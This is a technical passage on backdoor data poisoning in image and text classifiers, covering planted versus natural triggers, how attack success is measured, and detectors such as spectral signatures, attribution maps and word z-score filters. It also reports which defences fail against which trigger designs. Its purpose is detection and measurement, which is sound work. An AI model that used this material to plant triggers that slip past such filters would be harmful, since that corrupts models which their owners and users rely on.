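For images of CIFAR-10's size, with an overlap of 0.1% and an error of 10%, the bound is more than 10^3697 examples. For Iris, a small table of flower measurements, it is about ten.

The image figure is so large because the theorem treats two images as unrelated even if they differ in a single pixel, and it allows clean distributions that look nothing like photographs. Practical detectors rely on similarity between images, which the theorem does not assume. The bound also no longer holds when clean and poisoned examples cannot overlap, since the detector then only has to find one example that could never occur in clean data. The red square comes close to this case if the owner is sure that no clean photograph contains one. Pichler and colleagues accept that detectors can work in specific scenarios, but their theorem rules out a detector that works against every attack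 on every kind of data.

An owner may also have evidence from outside the dataset. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* separates correlations that exist in the world, such as waterbirds living near water, from those introduced when people collect data, and counts poisoning as a deliberate case of the latter. If cats wear hats in one collection but not in photographs from another source, the association probably came from how the data was collected. This comparison can't show whether someone planted the association deliberately, but the classifier should not use it either way.

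### What each kind of detector takes for granted

If every detector needs an assumption, its practical value depends on how often that assumption holds. Most of the pairs below come from Khaddaj and colleagues, but the row on early learning draws on the training experiments described above.

| What the detector relies on | Assumption | Case that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters or outliers in feature space | Poisoned and clean examples have different features | Poison designed to mix with clean examples |
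| The smallest change that works on every image | The trigger is small | A pasted hat |
| Effect on accuracy | Poisoned examples do not help the model classify clean ones | Clean-label poison |
| Examples whose loss falls quickly | The network learns the trigger early | A trigger with several target labels |
| Votes of models trained on separate parts of the data | Useful natural features occur in more examples than the poisoner can alter | Useful features that occur in only a few examples |
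| The group with the greatest feature strength | No natural feature of the same size is stronger | A saturated trigger |

A detector can still work against an attack that in principle violates its assumption. In the same eight settings, a method based on accuracy reduced the success rate to below 1% for two of the four clean-label attacks, and to 10% and 26% for the other two. In the attacks it handled well, the poisoned images had been altered to make their content hard to classify. Training on such images probably does little to improve accuracy on ordinary ones, so the assumption still roughly held. A detector can also fail on a simple attack. A clustering method left the success rate of one dirty-label attack at 88%, the same as without a defence.

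Feature-space methods work better in other settings. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) studied CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. When 0.01% of the training set is poisoned, a random batch of 1,024 images usually contains at most one poisoned image. That image's nearest neighbours in the batch are then clean and relatively far away, while clean images have close neighbours. With a ResNet-50 image encoder and poison fractions of up to 0.1%, a score that compares these distances had an AUROC of at least 97% for all ten attacks. With another type of encoder, it reached only 71% on a clean-label attack, although that attack rarely succeeded.

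When the researchers applied their method to CC3M, a public collection of images and captions, they found a backdoor that nobody had planted, triggered by a picture of a birthday cake. Finding it was useful for cleaning the data, but it would have counted as a false alarm in a test that counted only deliberate poison.

### Natural triggers in models that nobody attacked

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, searched 56 downloaded models for fixed input changes that caused consistent errors but would not change how a person classified the input. They found 315 such natural backdoors, with at least one in every model. Existing scanners for planted backdoors found at most 65. In one model that classified film reviews, adding the word "tomatoes" reversed the prediction for 90% of test reviews. In an ImageNet model, adding a patch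 of about 22 × 22 pixels, or 0.9% of the image, caused the model to assign 94% of the validation images to one class.

These figures come from a search that could try many patterns on a finished model and keep the best. They show that an effective pattern existed, but not that it was correlated with the label in the training data. The same search can also find a universal adversarial perturbation, a single change computed to fool a model on many inputs. However, Tao and colleagues traced the natural backdoors mainly to the composition of the datasets, with smaller contributions from network design and training.

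Later evidence suggests that natural triggers are usually weaker than planted ones. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a US intelligence research programme in which teams had to distinguish models with planted backdoors from clean ones. In a round on traffic signs, the evaluators searched for patches that matched the planted triggers in shape and position. Patches with optimised content worked better than black squares or random noise, but generally less reliably than the planted triggers, which the organisers had designed to succeed almost every time. The evaluators concluded that planted triggers were "effectively a different class of attack".

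The search conditions probably explain part of the difference from the 2022 result. The traffic-sign models had some training against small adversarial changes, and the evaluators limited the patches to forms that a planted trigger could take. When they allowed larger patches, the success rate was consistently high in both clean and poisoned models.

Natural triggers also cause false alarms. In most rounds, at least half the teams misjudged between 4% and 14% of the clean models. These models tended to have more adversarial training, and some came disproportionately from one dataset. Reese and colleagues treat them only as candidates for natural vulnerabilities, because a model can confuse detectors for other reasons.

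In *Securing Code Understanding*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison to models that process computer code, where a trigger may be an ordinary variable name. They found natural backdoors across 44 combinations of model, task and target. These were less effective than planted ones, but inputs containing them were harder to separate from clean inputs in feature space. The only defence tested that worked consistently was retraining the model to unlearn a trigger that had already been found. The measurable differences between natural and planted backdoors in these models qualify the claim that the two are indistinguishable, although the natural ones were harder to detect.

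The natural triggers also transferred between models fine-tuned on the same dataset. This is consistent with a cause in the data but does not prove one, because ordinary adversarial changes often transfer between models too.

### Consistency, rarity and content

A planted trigger usually goes with its label more consistently than a natural spurious feature. All 500 photographs with the red square are labeled "dog", whereas some landbirds stand in front of lakes. But careless data collection can produce an equally consistent link, like the one between the photographer's signature and waterbirds.

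Planted triggers are also usually rarer in clean data than a feature like water, which appears behind all kinds of birds, so the data contains fewer counterexamples to the false association. This too is a difference of degree, because a poisoner can use a common object such as a hat, and natural features can be rare. *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022) found that ordinary objects already present in a large photograph collection work well as triggers. Yang and colleagues found that ten examples of a rare photographic setting were enough to affect a network.

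Third, a planted trigger and a natural spurious feature differ in how much they depend on the rest of the input. In dirty-label poison, the rest of the input contradicts the label, whereas the rest of a photograph with water in it usually agrees with the label "waterbird".

In the one-weight example, suppose that a feature goes with the target label in 95% of the training examples that contain it, and that large weights are not penalised. As before, the content of the other 5% counts 4 points against the target label. If the content of the 95% also counts 4 points against it, as in dirty-label poisoning, the feature's weight settles at 4 + ln 19, or 6.9. If their content counts 4 points in favour, the weight settles at only 1.5. At test time, the feature has to outweigh 4 points of content from another class, so it succeeds only in the first case, although its correlation with the label is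 the same in both.

This difference also shrinks when the poisoner keeps the correct labels. A hat on an ordinary cat, like water behind a waterbird, then appears with an animal that also predicts the label. Conversely, the animal in some natural images is hard to recognize, for instance when a bird is small or blurred and the water behind it is clear.

*EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) uses dependence on content to test whether a trigger found by a scanner is natural. It looks for the smallest set of neurons whose values can be exchanged between two classes to swap the predictions, and then for the set that separates ordinary images from the same images with the trigger. If the two sets overlap strongly, it classifies the trigger as natural. One model, for example, classified 78% of hummingbird images as juncos when they carried a patch resembling a junco's eyes and beak.

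On models from the TrojAI programme, the test removed 78–100% of one scanner's false alarms but increased the number of missed backdoors by up to 30%. The test assumes that a planted trigger does not resemble the natural difference between the two classes. A poisoner who used a junco's beak as the trigger would violate this assumption.

*Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) proposes using these similarities to adapt methods against spurious correlations to backdoors, and backdoor detectors to accidental correlations. It suggests invariant features as a defence, meaning features that predict the label equally well in different environments. These would help against a trigger only if the trigger's link with the label varied between those environments. A poisoner could prevent that variation by contributing equally to every data source.

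Poisoners have a practical advantage over people who exploit natural features because they know the trigger before anyone trains the model. Tao and colleagues needed the trained model and some sample inputs to find the natural features they exploited. Sometimes, though, an attacker who knows the subject can make a good guess. Reese and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a classifier for aerial photographs that has learned to associate soccer fields with schools. An army could build a soccer field on its base so that the classifier would label the base as a school.

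## Measuring the effect in an image classifier

A researcher who has planted a red square knows what to test for and can measure its effect far more completely than the owner of a suspicious model can. The measurement here uses CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18, as many published tests do. *BackdoorBench* used a close variant of that network in 2024, with poison fractions of 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 10% of the whole training set. Without poison, its network had a clean accuracy of 93.65%.

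### Several poisoned networks and their clean twins

The researcher begins by training several poisoned networks, each with a clean twin. One pair isn't enough because accuracy also varies with the random seed, which determines the starting parameters and the order of the batches. *Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (2021) lists the clean accuracy of ten unattacked VGG-16 networks on CIFAR-10, which ranged from 93.25% to 94.00%, with a standard deviation of about 0.23 points. Ten much deeper ResNets ranged from 90.87% to 93.64%, so two clean networks of the same type can differ by almost three points.

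With five poisoned networks, five twins, and a standard deviation of 0.23 points, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 0.23 × √(2/5), or about 0.15 points. A drop in clean accuracy of less than 0.3 points could therefore easily be due to chance.

Results also vary with the choice of photographs to poison. *BackdoorBench* reports that attack success often fluctuates widely between repetitions that poison different random samples. In its tests, the selection method mattered at a poison fraction of 1% but made little difference at 10%. A researcher studying small amounts of poison should therefore draw a new sample for each seed. Otherwise all the networks are trained on the same 500 poisoned photographs, which may be unusually effective or ineffective, and the results look more consistent than they are.

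### Clean accuracy, class by class

The researcher then measures clean accuracy, which usually changes little. In *Prompting the Unseen* (2024), a clean ResNet-18 was 93.7% accurate on CIFAR-10, and networks backdoored by seven different attacks ranged from 92.6% to 94.1%. Each attack succeeded at least 98.7% of the time.

Overall accuracy may not show where the errors are. *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities* (2024) used the default settings of *BackdoorBench* and poisoned 10% of the training set. Poisoning with a patch left clean accuracy at 91.3%, but adding faint stripes to correctly labelled images lowered it to 84.5%, about nine points below the clean network in *BackdoorBench*.

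Overall accuracy probably drops because 10% of the CIFAR-10 training set is 5,000 images, exactly the size of one class. A clean-label attack that large poisons every image in the target class, and Turner and colleagues found that the network then fails to recognise the class without the trigger. One class in ten contributes at most ten percentage points to overall accuracy, which is consistent with the size of the drop. Measuring accuracy separately for each class would confirm this.

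### From accuracy under the trigger to a success rate

The attack success rate should leave out photographs of real dogs, the target class, but some published rates include them. This probably explains why the clean networks in the 2021 tables have "success rates" of 9.5–10.0%. Including the target class turns a true rate of A into roughly 0.1 + 0.9A. This barely changes the rate for a strong attack, from 97% to 97.3%, but it raises a rate of 5% after a repair to 14.5%.

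The measurement should then subtract the clean twin's rate, because a clean network also gives the target label to some triggered images. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, put triggers on CIFAR-10 test images from one source class at a time and recorded how often a clean network gave the target label. The rate was below 2% for most pairs of classes but 8.0% for one pair with the target label "cat". After they removed the poison and retrained, triggered images from that pair still got the target label 8.3% of the time. Without the clean network's rate for comparison, this would look like a backdoor that had partly survived.

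Other papers report accuracy under the trigger, which can be converted. In one of their 2023 tests, Khaddaj and colleagues measured a clean accuracy of 86.6%, and 19.9% after adding the trigger to all validation images. Suppose that the target-class images, a tenth of the total, all keep their correct label. The other nine classes then contribute the remaining 9.9 points, so the network still labels 9.9/90, or 11%, of their images correctly. Without a backdoor it would get about 86.6% of them right, so about 0.11/0.866, or 13%, escaped the trigger. The success rate is therefore roughly 87%. For ten equal classes, with clean accuracy C and triggered accuracy T, the general formula is:

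success ≈ 1 − (10T − 1)/(9C)

The conversion assumes that every additional error goes to the target label, but a patch can also cause errors by covering part of the object. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022) reports that its trigger lowered a clean network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 81.4% to 77.8%. The formula would give that network a success rate of about 7%, although it has no backdoor. The poisoned network's accuracy fell from 81.2% to 10.1%, a drop too large to be explained by the patch covering part of the object.

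*BackdoorBench* avoids the ambiguity by also reporting robust accuracy, the share of triggered images that still get their correct label. Robust accuracy and the success rate can add up to less than 100%, because some triggered images get neither the correct label nor the target label. After repairs, the share of such images was smallest on CIFAR-10 and largest on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. A repaired network can therefore stop giving the target label and still misclassify many triggered images.

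### Fading and moving the trigger

A single success rate covers only one version of the trigger. To plot a curve, the researcher keeps the trained networks fixed and varies the test trigger, for instance by blending the red square into the photograph at different opacities. The figures below are invented and continue the earlier red-square example.

| Opacity of the square at test time | Poisoned network: prediction "dog" | Clean twin: prediction "dog" |
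|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 20% | 3% | 1.0% |
| 40% | 22% | 1.0% |
| 60% | 71% | 1.1% |
| 80% | 93% | 1.1% |
| 100% | 97% | 1.1% |

As the opacity rises, each photograph moves along a straight line from its plain version to its triggered one and may cross the decision boundary on the way. If each photograph crosses only once, the curve shows the share that have crossed by each opacity. Half have crossed by an opacity of about 51%, based on interpolation between the 40% and 60% rows. A steep curve means the crossing points lie close together, so the network responds to the square in much the same way whatever the photograph shows.

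Photographs can also cross back over the decision boundary, especially if the test trigger is much stronger than the one in training. The researcher can check this by recording each photograph's margin instead of only the prediction.

*BackdoorBench* ran such tests with three kinds of trigger. For a pattern blended into the whole image and for faint stripes, stronger test triggers generally worked better, as long as the training trigger was strong enough for the network to learn. Networks that learned from weak triggers responded to a wider range of test trigger strengths. This is consistent with the linear models described earlier, in which a very strong training trigger needs only a small weight.

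Changing the trigger's position had a less regular effect. On CIFAR-10, a network trained with a patch in the top left corner also responded to one in the top right, but not to one in either bottom corner. Random left-right mirroring during training would explain this, since it moves the patch to the other top corner. But the pattern disappeared on CIFAR-100, so mirroring may not be the whole explanation. Networks generally responded to a wider range of altered triggers as the poison fraction rose.

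A response curve covers only the changes the researcher thought to try, so it can miss alternative triggers that look quite different from the square.

### How far an image is from the target label

The response curve follows the boundary in the trigger's direction. The shortest route to the target label may lead elsewhere, and the researcher can estimate its length from the margin. If m(x) is the margin of "dog" on photograph x, and ∇m(x) lists how fast it changes with each colour value, the distance to the boundary is approximately

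|m(x)| / ‖∇m(x)‖

If "dog" trails by 6 points and the margin rises by 0.04 points per step of colour value in the steepest direction, the estimated distance to the boundary is 150 steps. The slope changes in a deep network as the image moves towards the boundary, so the researcher would normally recompute it repeatedly. Any crossing found this way gives an upper limit on the distance, because a better search might find a shorter route.

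The comparison needs both networks, with and without the square. In these invented figures, a minus sign means that the image is outside the "dog" region:

| | Plain horse | Horse with the square |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned network | −150 | +220 |
| Clean twin | −160 | −155 |

The square moves the photograph by 370 steps relative to the boundary in the poisoned network and by 5 in the twin. The difference of 365 is the effect of the poison. On the plain horse the two networks hardly differ, so measuring distances on ordinary images alone could miss the backdoor.

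This can happen because a change tailored to one image can have a much shorter Euclidean length than the trigger. A 3 × 3 square changes 27 colour values by up to 255 steps each, so its length is at most 255 × √27, or about 1,325 steps. Abad and colleagues found tailored changes of at most 8 steps per colour value. Even if those changes altered all 3,072 values, their length was at most 8 × √3,072, or about 443 steps.

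### Which pixels the network uses

Unlike these measurements, an attribution map is meant to show directly which part of the picture the network responds to, by scoring each pixel's importance to the prediction. The simplest kind, a saliency map, uses the size of the gradient at each pixel. Grad-CAM uses a late layer of the network to produce a coarser map of the regions that contribute to a label.

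*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) tests saliency maps and Grad-CAM by adding a white 5 × 5 square to the top left corner of every car image in the training set and to none of the cat images. On test images with the square, the peak of the saliency map fell on it 96% of the time and the peak of the Grad-CAM map 100% of the time. On images without the square, the saliency peak still fell on the empty corner 56% of the time and the Grad-CAM peak 92% of the time.

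The result for the empty corner is more informative because an empty corner has nothing conspicuous in it, whereas a white square might stand out in any map. The network could well be using the empty corner, since a corner without a square was perfect evidence for "cat" in the training data. A clean twin is still needed to check whether Grad-CAM tends to highlight corners in general.

In very simple networks, the parameters can show the effect. Yang and colleagues trained a network on MNIST in which every pixel has its own weights, and plotted the largest weight leaving each pixel. The corner that held their pattern was unimportant without poison, and its weights grew as the number of patterned training images rose from 10 to 2,000. A ResNet applies the same weights at every position in the image, so it has no equivalent plot.

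### When nobody knows what to look for

In these examples, the researcher knew where the square was. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked whether attribution maps also help someone who doesn't know what to look for. They trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dog breeds, after adding a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the images in one class. They counted a network as relying on the signal if it assigned more than 85% of images from other classes to that class once the signal was added. For networks trained without the signal, the figure was below 10%.

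They compared maps using a visual similarity index that is 1 for identical images. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2–0.4 means weak similarity, 0.5–0.7 moderate and above 0.75 high. The table shows their results for the tag on hand X-rays with two of the four mapping methods. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient map that passes only positive signals back through the network.

| Maps compared | Gradient | Guided backpropagation |
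|---|---|---|
| Network that relies on the tag, tagged image; ideal map showing only the tag | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Normal network, tagged image; the same ideal map | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| The two networks, both on an image without the tag | 0.37 | 0.75 |

The maps highlighted the tag almost as clearly when the network did not use it, so a bright tag is poor evidence that the network relies on it. The last row represents an engineer who has only ordinary images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the engineer would not notice the problem from the maps. That is clear for guided backpropagation, but a similarity of 0.37 is weak by their own scale, and interpreting it requires knowing how much the maps of two normal networks differ. None of the methods worked reliably for the blurred background, which has no visible outline.

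In their study, 200 participants saw a classifier's predictions, usually with some kind of explanation, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend it for use. About half had trained a machine learning model before. For a classifier that relied on a spurious signal, the median rating was 4 without explanations and 3 with attribution maps, whether or not the participants had been warned about such signals. The only group that clearly rejected the classifier, with a median of 2, had been warned and had also seen a test of how strongly the classifier responded to named concepts, including the spurious one.

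In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied that the maps contain more information than people can see in them. They also criticised the similarity measure, which in a synthetic test gave maps of pure noise a score of 0.965 and ideal maps a score of 1.000.

As an alternative, they trained 100 networks that relied on an added feature and 100 that didn't, using simple computer-generated shapes. They then trained a separate classifier to tell from a single map which kind of network had produced it. When the feature was a small square, this classifier was right 79.9% of the time on networks it had not seen before, compared with 50% for guessing. Its accuracy was only 59.0% on images that neither contained the square nor belonged to the class associated with it. Unlike the human user, the classifier had already learned from networks with the same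 kind of square, so these results don't show whether it would recognise an unfamiliar kind of trigger.

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Feature salience*, that the maps mainly reflect what is conspicuous in the test image. They used 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs, and trained three groups of networks. The first group was trained with a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, the second with it on half of each, and the third without it. The first group did use the watermark, since its AUROC was 92% on test images with the same imbalance but fell to 79% when the watermark was equally common in both classes.

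All five mapping methods nevertheless gave watermarked areas about twice the average importance, whichever group the network came from. The presence of the watermark in the test image explained 45–67% of the variation in importance, while whether the watermark had been informative during training explained at most 3%. The methods gave the watermark even more importance in networks trained without watermarks than in those that had learned to use it. An edge-detection filter, which involves no network, produced similar maps.

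In a further test, Clark and colleagues reversed the numbers that encode light and dark, without changing the picture. Two of the methods then assigned less importance to the watermarked area than to the same area without a watermark. A map of what the network had learned should not depend on how light and dark are encoded.

The watermark in that study was a weaker clue than a typical trigger because it appeared on only a fifth of the cats, and the study did not test Grad-CAM. Its result therefore doesn't contradict the textbook's finding about the empty corner, but it does mean that a bright red square on one poisoned network's map proves little. The researcher should compare that map with the clean twin's map of the same photograph, then cover the highlighted area to see whether the prediction changes.

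Other recent methods look for patterns across many attribution maps, so nobody has to spot the feature in a single picture. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) adds up importance within meaningful parts of the image and found planted features that occurred in only a small fraction of images. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) divides images into blocks, ranks the blocks by importance and tests statistically whether the rankings differ between models. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) groups similar maps instead of simply averaging them, because averaging can hide a feature that changes position. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026) recommends clustering maps from deeper layers, where features that overlap in the picture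 may be easier to separate. All of these methods start from attribution maps, so they can inherit the bias towards conspicuous features unless they also compare the results with a suitable control network.

Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, map the training images instead. They compute the cosine between the test image's gradient and each training image's gradient, the same measure that gradient matching uses to design poison. They then calculate which pixels of the training image affect this cosine most. They report that the method exposed patch-based shortcuts that ordinary maps missed. It could lead directly to the poisoned photographs and the square in them, but only if the owner already has a triggered horse to examine.

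### A separate cluster among the features

Poison can also leave a trace inside the network that is detectable without a triggered test image. In a poisoned training set, the photographs labelled "dog" include both real dogs and other things with a red square. If the network represents the square strongly, the two groups have different average features, and this difference spreads out the features of the whole set along one direction. Tran and colleagues call this spread a spectral signature.

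Their method trains a network on the suspicious data and then treats each label separately. It collects the features φ(xᵢ) of all training images with that label, subtracts their average φ̄, and finds the direction v in which they vary most. The outlier score of an image is

((φ(xᵢ) − φ̄) · v)²

The method removes the highest-scoring images from every label, because the target label is unknown, and then trains a new network on the rest. For each label, it removes 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned images the owner considers possible. If that maximum is 500, it removes 750 images per label, or about 15% of the CIFAR-10 training set in total.

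The mathematics shows when v points towards the poison. Let ε be the poisoned share of the images with that label, and Δ the difference between the average features of the poisoned and clean images. The mixture adds ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² to the variance along Δ. If neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction, the method is guaranteed to separate them almost completely when

‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

In the red-square example, 500 of about 5,450 images labelled "dog" are poisoned, so ε is 9.2% and the averages must lie about 8σ apart to meet the condition. With only five poisoned images, they must lie about 77σ apart. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so smaller distances may also work.

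In the 2018 experiments, the triggers were single pixels or small shapes on CIFAR-10 images of one source class. The table shows four of the results.

| Target label | Poisoned images added | Success before | Poisoned images left | Success after | Clean network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 250 | 74.2% | 57 | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Dog | 250 | 89.8% | 7 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Cat | 250 | 98.6% | 0 | 8.3% | 8.0% |
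| Horse | 500 | 99.8% | 0 | 1.2% | 0.8% |

Clean accuracy stayed between 92% and 93%. The method failed when Tran and colleagues applied it directly to pixels, where the ordinary variation between photographs hides the trigger. It still worked when they merged cats and dogs into one varied class called "pets".

Later tests were less favourable. Khaddaj and colleagues applied the method to their eight attacks in 2023 and reported accuracy under the trigger, which I converted to success rates with the formula above. After the defence, three of the four dirty-label attacks still succeeded about 73%, 95% and 96% of the time. The fourth fell from 49% to 11%, and the four clean-label attacks ended between 2% and 20%. In two of the three cases where the defence failed, 2,500 images, or 5% of the training set, were poisoned, so they were no longer a small minority within their label. That can't be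 the only reason, because the third case had only 1.5% poison. *BackdoorBench* also found that the trigger usually survived this defence more often as the poison fraction rose.

Some attacks are designed to leave no separate cluster. *Prompting the Unseen* reports CIFAR-10 success rates of 99.8% for one that uses a blended pattern and 100% for one that uses patches. A missing spectral signature is therefore weak evidence that the data is clean.

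A researcher who knows the trigger can look for internal traces more directly. *BackdoorBench* fed its networks equal numbers of clean and triggered images and recorded which images activated each neuron most. In each layer, it then picked the neuron whose most-activating images included the highest share of triggered ones. Across three types of network, this share was higher where the attack succeeded more often.

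### Which steps need the trigger

Several of these measurements are available only to someone who knows the trigger, and the others have requirements of their own.

| Measurement | Must the trigger be known? | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | No | A clean twin to detect small drops |
| Attack success rate | Yes | A clean twin |
| Response curve | Yes | A clean twin |
| Distance to the target label | Only for triggered images | A clean twin and a list of labels to try |
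| Attribution maps | Not to compute them, but usually to interpret them | Images that contain the trigger, and a clean twin |
| Spectral signature | No | The training data and a limit on the number of poisoned images |

An owner who doesn't know the trigger usually also has no matching model trained on clean data. They can use a method such as *Neural Cleanse* to recover a substitute trigger and measure its success rate and response curve, but the planted trigger may behave differently.

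## Measuring the effect in a text classifier

Text comes divided into words, so an owner who doesn't know the trigger can start looking for it by counting words, before training a model. In the poisoned film reviews, "mb" occurs almost only in sentences labelled "negative". A list of the words most strongly associated with each label would therefore have "mb" near the top, along with many words that weren't planted.

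### A score for every word and label

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, proposed a z-score for building such lists:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Here n is the number of times the word occurs in the training set, p̂ is the share of those occurrences with the label, and p₀ is the share expected if the word were unrelated to the label. The denominator is the typical size of a chance deviation. A score of 2 is unremarkable in a vocabulary of thousands of words, because some will reach it by chance. For SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs with about 28,000 different words, the strict correction that Gardner and colleagues used puts the threshold near 5.

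If half the labels are negative and a word occurs only with the negative label, the numerator of z is 0.5 and the denominator is 0.5/√n, so z equals √n. A word used 100 times has a z-score of 10. With 1% of the SST-2 training set poisoned, "mb" occurs in 673 sentences and has a z-score of about 26.

An ordinary word can score almost as high. Suppose "dull" occurs 1,000 times, 85% of them in negative sentences. Its score is 0.35/(0.5/√1,000), or about 22. With 2,000 uses and the same 85%, it would score 31, higher than "mb" with its 673 uses. Any word that consistently appears more often with one label scores higher in a larger dataset, so the list of suspicious words grows with the data even if nobody poisons anything.

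Ranking words by p̂ alone would put "mb" ahead of "dull", but it would also put every word that occurs once at the top for the label it appears with. When the labels are evenly split, such a word has a z-score of only 1.

Gardner and colleagues would object to "dull" as well. They argue that no single word should determine the label in a test of language understanding, since "amazing" can appear in a sarcastic or negated sentence. But they accept that using "amazing" makes sense if the goal is only to classify film reviews accurately. The score measures the strength of an association, and the owner still has to decide whether the association is false.

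### Filtering the training data

In 2023, He and colleagues used the score to filter training data. They compute it for every word, select words that score about 18 standard deviations or more from the average, and remove every training example that pairs such a word with the label it predicts. The cut-off depends on the spread of the scores. If the average is near zero, a score of 26 for "mb" exceeds the cut-off only when the standard deviation is below about 1.4.

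The researchers tested the filter on SST-2 and three other datasets, OLID (offensive and inoffensive messages), AG News (news items on four topics) and QNLI (questions paired with sentences that may answer them). They poisoned 20% of each training set with one of three triggers. The first was rare words such as "mb". The second was a fixed sentence, "I watched this movie" in SST-2 and "no cross, no crown" elsewhere. For the third, software rewrote each text to open with a subordinate clause, which turned "it's a charming and often affecting journey" into "when he's charming, he's charming".

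In each cell below, the first figure is the share of poisoned examples the word filter missed, and the second is the share of clean examples it removed.

| Dataset | Rare words | Fixed sentence | Sentence pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 24.6% | 1.2% / 26.5% |
| OLID | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 3.9% | 1.2% / 1.1% |
| AG News | 0.0% / 3.6% | 0.0% / 5.5% | 25.9% / 12.1% |
| QNLI | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.3% | 0.5% / 2.9% |

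When the trigger was the fixed sentence, the filter probably removed so many clean SST-2 examples because the sentence's words are common in film reviews. Once the filter treats "this" or "movie" as suspicious, it removes clean negative reviews that contain the word. The sentence pattern has no trigger word, but rewriting a text to fit it tends to add words like "when" and "if", which is apparently enough for the filter to work in three of the four datasets.

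On AG News, the word filter missed 25.9% of the rewritten texts. He and colleagues therefore added a filter that scores grammatical structure, using the path of categories from the whole sentence down to each word. Applying this filter before the word filter reduced the missed share to 7.2% but removed 32.1% of the clean examples. Scoring pairs of neighbouring words did not help against rare-word triggers, because the poisoner inserts "mb" at random positions. The trigger has a different neighbour nearly every time, so no single pair becomes frequent.

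The researchers then trained BERT, a pretrained language model similar to RoBERTa, on the data that remained after both filters. Before filtering, every attack succeeded at least 95.9% of the time. The table gives the success rate after filtering, followed by the rate for a model trained on clean data.

| Dataset | Rare words | Fixed sentence | Sentence pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 9.0% / 9.0% | 3.4% / 2.9% | 29.7% / 16.9% |
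| OLID | 32.8% / 32.6% | 37.1% / 38.5% | 59.3% / 59.0% |
| AG News | 0.7% / 0.6% | 0.7% / 0.7% | 99.5% / 4.1% |
| QNLI | 5.6% / 5.4% | 5.2% / 4.2% | 19.1% / 3.9% |

On OLID, the clean model gives the target label almost as often as the models trained on filtered data, so the attack success rates there are little evidence that the filters failed. The filters did fail against the sentence-pattern attack on AG News. They removed about 93% of the poisoned texts, but the remaining 1,550 or so, about 2.3% of the filtered training set, were enough for the attack to succeed 99.5% of the time.

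A poison fraction of 20% is large. In SST-2 it means about 13,470 sentences, twenty times as many as in the running example, and a trigger in so many sentences has a very high z-score. He and colleagues tried smaller fractions only with the sentence pattern. With 1% of QNLI poisoned, the word filter missed 0.4% of the poison and reduced the success rate from 87.1% to 4.4%. With 1% of SST-2 poisoned, it missed 17.1%, and the rate fell only from 75.6% to 38.2%. *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (2026) also uses a smaller fraction, testing a defence on SST-2 with the word "cf" in 5% of the training set.

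### The same correlation in different models

Word counts in the training data can't predict how far a particular model will rely on the association. He and colleagues trained several models on QNLI after filtering out most of the sentence-pattern poison. The attack succeeded 19.1% of the time on BERT and 60.3% of the time on the RoBERTa model of similar size. In Kirci and Gursoy's clean-label tests, the trigger's link with the target label was equally consistent whichever texts carried it, but the average success rate depended strongly on the choice of texts.

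Gardner and colleagues tested how much trained models relied on individual words by giving them a single word as the entire input. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z-scores with the 50 lowest. The label's average probability was 7.9 to 14.7 percentage points higher for the high-scoring words in a model trained on SNLI, but only 2.2 points higher in one trained on a dataset about a hundredth of the size. One-word inputs are very unnatural, as the researchers point out, so the figures may not carry over to words in a sentence.

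### Inserting the suspected word

A more natural test inserts the suspected word into real sentences that the model has not seen in training. The researcher takes positive reviews, adds the word at a random position in each, and counts how many the model now labels "negative". The same reviews with neutral words of similar frequency show how much damage any odd insertion does. The researcher then repeats all of this on the clean twin. These figures for 1,000 positive reviews are invented:

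| Inserted into each review | Poisoned model: "negative" | Clean twin: "negative" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70 | 70 |
| Neutral rare words (average) | 90 | 90 |
| "mb" | 990 | 92 |
| "dull" | 600 | 598 |

"mb" produces 900 more negative labels than a neutral word in the poisoned model, but only 2 more in the twin. The poison therefore accounts for 898 of the 1,000 reviews, or 89.8%, which is somewhat lower than the raw success rate of 99%. For "dull", the same subtraction gives 510 − 508 = 2, because the word is ordinary evidence of a bad review and both models respond strongly to it.

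An owner who has no matching model trained on clean data can still compare the effect of "mb" with that of neutral words. But "dull" would also look like a trigger in this comparison, and only a person who knows English could rule it out.

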